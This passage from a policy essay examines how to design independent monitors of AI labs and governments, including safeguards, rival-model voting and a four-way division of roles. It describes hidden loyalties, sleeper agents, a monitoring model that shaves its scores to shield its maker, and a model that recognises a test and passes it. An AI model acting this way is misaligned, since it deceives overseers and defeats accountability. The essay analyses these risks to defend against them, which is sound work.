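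| A county switches the system off and puts nothing in its place | Probably not | Obstruction |
| A government says that a ranking misreads its company law | Yes, by reading the law | Challenge |
| Managers look for data changes that will restore a country's rank | No, because the rank no longer depends on the facts | Obstruction |
| A lab asks an adjudicator to test whether cooling pumps set off the detector | Yes | Challenge |
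| A lab refuses to preserve its logs until its appeal is over | No | Obstruction |

On this test, France could have protected its judges with a narrower law. It could have punished threats and harassment, and let researchers compare judges identified only by codes, while an independent body kept the list of names. Researchers could then have shown that two judges in one court differed widely without identifying either judge to an angry litigant.

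The test should apply only to how an institution handles data, systems and results. A lab that publicly campaigns to abolish the monitor is taking part in politics, even if abolition would leave nobody able to detect its misconduct. A monitor that punished such a campaign as obstruction would be abusing its power.

### When the monitor turns to coercion

Besides the danger that labs will capture their regulator, Mehta warns that a government could use safety reporting to coerce or punish them. A coordinator that receives every lab's reports could track what the labs' models can do, force labs to cooperate with intelligence services, or order them to build backdoors into their models.

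This could happen without any change to the system. Mehta wants labs to start reporting voluntarily, so that a later law can build on what works, but a hostile government could make the same reporting compulsory. Mehta therefore wants the safeguards in place from the first pilot. Each safeguard would protect labs from the state, but a lab could also use it to hide something.

| Safeguard | How it limits the monitor | How a guilty lab could use it |
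|---|---|---|
| Purpose limits, with penalties | Officials can't pass safety data to a spy agency or a political campaign | It could argue that evidence of a different offence is off limits |
| Data minimisation | Reports cover dangerous capabilities and security, without model weights, user data or trade secrets | It could leave out the details that would expose a false report |
| Oversight board with seats for labs and civil society | The board publishes reports on how officials use the data | Its representative might learn who is under inquiry |
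| Judicial review | A court can overturn a decision to put a lab under stricter rules or escalate a case | It could use the case to buy time |
| Sunset clause | The system ends unless the legislature renews it | It could lobby against renewal |

Simple changes would close some of these gaps. For example, lab representatives could receive reports on data use only after an inquiry has closed. Data minimisation is a harder problem because inspectors sometimes need the raw logs to catch a lie. A monitor could ask for short reports routinely and get an adjudicator's approval before opening anything more detailed.

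The goals of preventing abuse by the monitor and overcoming resistance by the monitored conflict most sharply over sunset clauses. In the United States, repealing a law against the president's will takes two thirds of both houses of Congress, so an abusive president could keep a permanent monitoring system with the support of just over a third of one house. With a sunset clause, the system would end unless Congress voted to keep it. But under the Senate's traditional filibuster rule, 41 of its 100 members can block most bills, so labs could end the monitoring by persuading 41 senators to block its renewal.

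One compromise would be to let the monitor's powers expire but still require labs to preserve their logs. An abusive monitor would lose its access on the set date, and labs would still be barred from destroying evidence of wrongdoing while Congress debated renewal. A later legislature could restore the monitoring and examine the logs from the gap.

Mehta accepts that all these remedies only reduce the risk, and calls this a basic limitation of any design with a central coordinator. A government that ignores court orders would probably ignore purpose limits too. The best protection against such a government is to collect less data.

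### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Events in June 2026 showed how much leverage a government can have over a lab. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request.

President Trump's June order on testing frontier models disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports one view that a licensing system now exists in practice. A lab that has watched a rival lose its best products for 19 days will probably treat the government's next "voluntary" request as mandatory.

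The withdrawal doesn't prove abuse, since the officials may have had sound security reasons and a government needs some power to stop a dangerous model quickly. But Anthropic had clashed with the Department of War, so retaliation is possible. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* credits that dispute with bringing autonomous weapons and surveillance to Congress's attention. To rule out retaliation, an outsider would need to see the evidence behind the order and check whether officials would have treated another lab the same way.

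A predictive monitor could make such an order easier to justify. Officials could point to a high score and say that the system, not the minister, had singled out the lab. The danger would be greater in Mehta's example, where American labs send their reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency. The same department would then read a lab's confidential reports and have the power to take its models off the market.

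Ordinary judicial review would have come too late to help, since few courts decide a complicated case in 19 days. A better rule would let the government suspend a model immediately but require the government to give its evidence to an independent adjudicator within a few days. The suspension would end automatically unless the adjudicator renewed it, as with the seven-day limit on stopping a training run suggested earlier.

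### Officials who might refuse an order

Monitoring a government raises a different danger, because it may expose officials who are protecting the public. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that civil servants help democracies survive by resisting abuses of power. They can delay work, leak information or refuse to cooperate because politicians can't fully observe what they do or believe. AI is making them easier to observe, as states collect more data on their officials and AI tools can merge records that used to sit in separate systems. A leader with authoritarian aims could use these tools to find and punish disloyal officials in large numbers.

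Forethought gives the example of South Korean commanders who refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024. Their refusal probably prevented something much worse, but a president who could have predicted it might have replaced them beforehand.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that autocrats who use this kind of surveillance must also choose a threshold for raising an alarm. If they set it low, they punish loyal people and provoke a backlash, but if they set it high, they miss real threats. The article describes China as swinging between tightening control and abruptly loosening it.

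But these errors may hurt an autocrat less than an honest monitor. Suppose 100 of 10,000 officials would refuse an unlawful order, and a system flags 80% of them and 5% of the rest. It flags 80 refusers and 495 loyal officials, so only about 14% of those flagged would refuse. A leader who dismissed all 575 would lose many useful people, but only 20 refusers would remain, and they would have good reason to keep quiet. The backlash would matter even less to a leader who could replace the dismissed officials with AI.

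#### Watching a ministry without watching its staff

Some institutional data contain almost no information about individual employees. A monitor can compare a court's deadline with the date a ministry complied, or a contract's price with those of similar contracts, without knowing who handled the file. Power readings from a data centre don't show who started a computing job. Zero Trust, by contrast, monitored individual officials and examined even their relatives' property.

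Job logs and edited tender documents identify people, so the institution could replace names with codes before sending the records, and keep the key. If a flag led to an inquiry, the inspector could ask an adjudicator to reveal one person's name for one stated reason. Codes protect people poorly in a small office, where colleagues can often work out who approved a file on a certain day, so the monitor should publish results only for larger groups.

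An inquiry sometimes has to name people, such as the official who signed a rigged contract or the employee who started a secret training run. The monitor can at least refuse to score employees, and it can delete the names of those the inquiry clears.

The choice of target matters even more than the choice of data. A system that predicts whether a ministry will miss a court's deadline helps enforce the law against the government. A one-line change to the target, from a court's deadline to a minister's, could let somebody use the same records to find offices that are slow to obey the minister. The law should therefore forbid any target based on loyalty, on delay in carrying out a political order, or on contact with journalists, lawmakers or a whistleblowing office.

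These rules make the French ban easier to defend. A government that wanted obedient courts could use statistics to find the judges who most often ruled against it. But the justice ministry knows who works in its courts, so hiding judges' names from the public wouldn't hide them from the ministry. A rule against using such statistics in promotions or discipline would address that danger more directly.

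As governments automate, AI systems will carry out more of the conduct worth watching. Forethought wants the US government to log its use of AI comprehensively and automatically flag suspicious behaviour to a body such as a special court or a congressional committee. AI systems produce records as they work, so in principle they are much easier to audit than people, and the monitor could read these logs without spying on any employee. But the logs only help if somebody independent acts on them. When AI systems replace the officials who might have refused an order, the monitor may become the last check on that order, which makes control of the monitor more valuable to an autocrat.

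### Models made by the labs under watch

A monitor will want a strong AI model for work such as reading thousands of internal messages. The strongest models come from the labs it would watch, so it would depend on those labs. A lab could raise the price, cut off access during an inquiry, or replace the model with a version that behaves differently. If the model runs on the lab's servers, the lab might also see which documents the monitor is studying.

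A hidden loyalty would be worse. Forethought warns that a developer could build a model that appears to serve the public while secretly advancing a small group's interests. The head of a lab could tell its AI workers to make the next generation of models loyal to him, and those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", test models that hide their true goals until they can act on them, but nobody has shown that a lab has built a hidden loyalty into a model it sells.

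A disloyal model in a monitoring system could protect its maker by reporting a somewhat lower score than the evidence justifies. Suppose the evidence justifies a score of 14% and the alarm level is 10%. The model could prevent the flag by reporting 8%, and an analyst who saw only that case would probably accept it as a matter of judgement. Even without a secret plan, a model might be lenient because its training included many of its maker's own descriptions of how careful the company is.

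#### Several models from rival makers

The monitor could buy models from competing labs and compare their judgements. For example, labs A, B and C might each supply a model that detects 80% of real breaches and wrongly flags 1% of honest cases. The table shows how different rules would work when the monitor investigates Lab A, assuming the models err independently. In the last column, Lab B's model always flags Lab A because Lab B is trying to frame its competitor.

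| Rule for flagging Lab A | Recall if all models are honest | Recall if A's model always clears A | False alarms if all are honest | False alarms if B's model always flags A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's model flags it | 80% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Any of the three flags it | 99% | 96% | 3% | 100% |
| At least two of the three flag it | 90% | 64% | 0.03% | 2% |
| Either B's or C's model flags it | 96% | 96% | 2% | 100% |
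| Both B's and C's models flag it | 64% | 64% | 0.01% | 1% |

If the monitor ignores Lab A's own model and acts when either of the other two flags Lab A, a model biased toward Lab A can't block an inquiry. But either rival could then start an inquiry into Lab A on its own. Requiring flags from two of the three models prevents one lab from framing another, but it misses more than a third of breaches if A's model always clears A. Since a flag leads only to an inquiry, the monitor could have a human read any case in which the models disagree.

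The real figures would probably be worse, because the models' errors wouldn't be independent. Mehta lists overlapping training data, shared cloud providers and staff moving between labs among the ways problems can spread through the industry. Three models trained on similar text might all fail to detect the same trick. The labs could also share an interest in weak enforcement, in which case their models might be lenient with all of them.

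#### Open-weight models

A monitor can run its own copy of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The maker then can't see the monitor's questions, cut off access or change the model after testing. Outside researchers can study the exact version the monitor uses, and a lab disputing a flag could ask an adjudicator to run the model again.

Open-weight models usually lag some months behind the best closed ones, and many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies. An American or European monitor might worry about hidden loyalties in those too. Inspecting the weights doesn't solve this, because nobody can reliably read a model's intentions from them. Further training may not remove a hidden behaviour either. Mehta cites experiments in which deceptive behaviour survived standard safety training, but adds that researchers don't yet know whether this applies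 to the models that labs sell.

A monitor doesn't need the best model for much of its work. Ordinary code can check whether a report arrived on time, and a modest model can sort documents by subject. The supply problem mostly affects harder targets, such as whether managers knew about an undeclared run, so starting with simple targets also makes the monitor less dependent on labs.

#### Outside testing

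Forethought recommends auditing models for secret loyalties by examining the models, their training data and their training code. It also recommends lab security strong enough that even senior executives can't tamper with a model unnoticed. Testers from several independent groups would be harder to deceive or pressure than a single team.

A monitor could also run a name-swap test. It would name the model's maker in half of a set of realistic case files and a rival in the other half, then compare how often each half was flagged. The test would need about 80 files under each name to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the flag rate from 80% to 60%. Detecting smaller biases would take many more files.

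A model might pass this test by recognising that it was a test. It might also identify its maker from the coding style in real files, even after the monitor removed the names. Forethought expects hidden loyalties to be especially hard to detect when a lab is technically far ahead of its overseers. A clean result should therefore increase a monitor's confidence only modestly.

The three answers protect against different problems, so a monitor should combine them. It could use ordinary code and its own copy of a tested open-weight model for routine cases, and send hard ones to models from several rival labs. Human reviewers should also read a random sample of the cases the models cleared, because a disloyal model would do harm by clearing cases it should have flagged, and reviewers who read only flagged cases would never see those.

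### Four separate roles

Many of the problems in this section arise because one body, or the monitored institution itself, controls too many parts of the system. Dividing the work among four bodies would make such abuses harder.

| Role | Who could do it for AI labs | What it should not control |
|---|---|---|
| Data holder | Utilities, cloud companies and labs, with a legal duty to preserve records | Whether a request for data is justified |
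| Target-setter | A legislature, advised by a regulator | The data or score of any particular lab |
| Operator | An audit institute with its own budget | The target, the alarm level or the penalty |
| Adjudicator | A court, or experts whom a court appoints | The operator's budget or choice of cases |

With this division, a minister who wanted to punish a lab would have to corrupt more than one body. An operator could invent a high score, but the adjudicator would ask for the underlying readings, and the utility would have its own copy. A lab that captured the operator still couldn't delete the records held elsewhere. The separation would fail if one president could appoint and dismiss the heads of all the public bodies. Those heads need different appointing authorities, and terms that don't all end at the same election.

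The first drawback of dividing the powers is delay. Suppose the utility takes two days to release its readings, the operator takes two days to score them, and the adjudicator uses the full 12 hours allowed for a disputed inspection. The inspector can then enter after four and a half days. If each body also sends back one question and this doubles the time, the inspector enters after nine days. By then, the 100,000 chips in the invented case would be only five days from the legal threshold. An agency with all four powers could have inspected on the first day.

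Standing agreements would save some of this time. The utility could send readings automatically, and an adjudicator could be on call every day. The operator should also need no one's approval to order a lab to preserve its logs, because such an order does little harm to an honest lab. Closing a site would still require a second body's approval, except in an emergency that the law defines in advance.

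The second drawback is that each body can blame another. If a secret run goes undetected, the operator can say that the readings arrived late, the utility can say that nobody marked the request as urgent, and the legislature can say that it relied on expert advice about the target. All of them can blame the AI model. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, call arrangements in which responsibility is lost this way "ethics sinks". They argue that these sinks result from how people design an organisation and that AI doesn't make them inevitable.

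The law could therefore make one named official responsible for each step, including the decision to rely on a model's score. Officials should sign every handover and record the time. After a missed breach or a wrongful closure, an auditor from outside all four bodies could use those records to find out who had the evidence, when they received it and what they did next.
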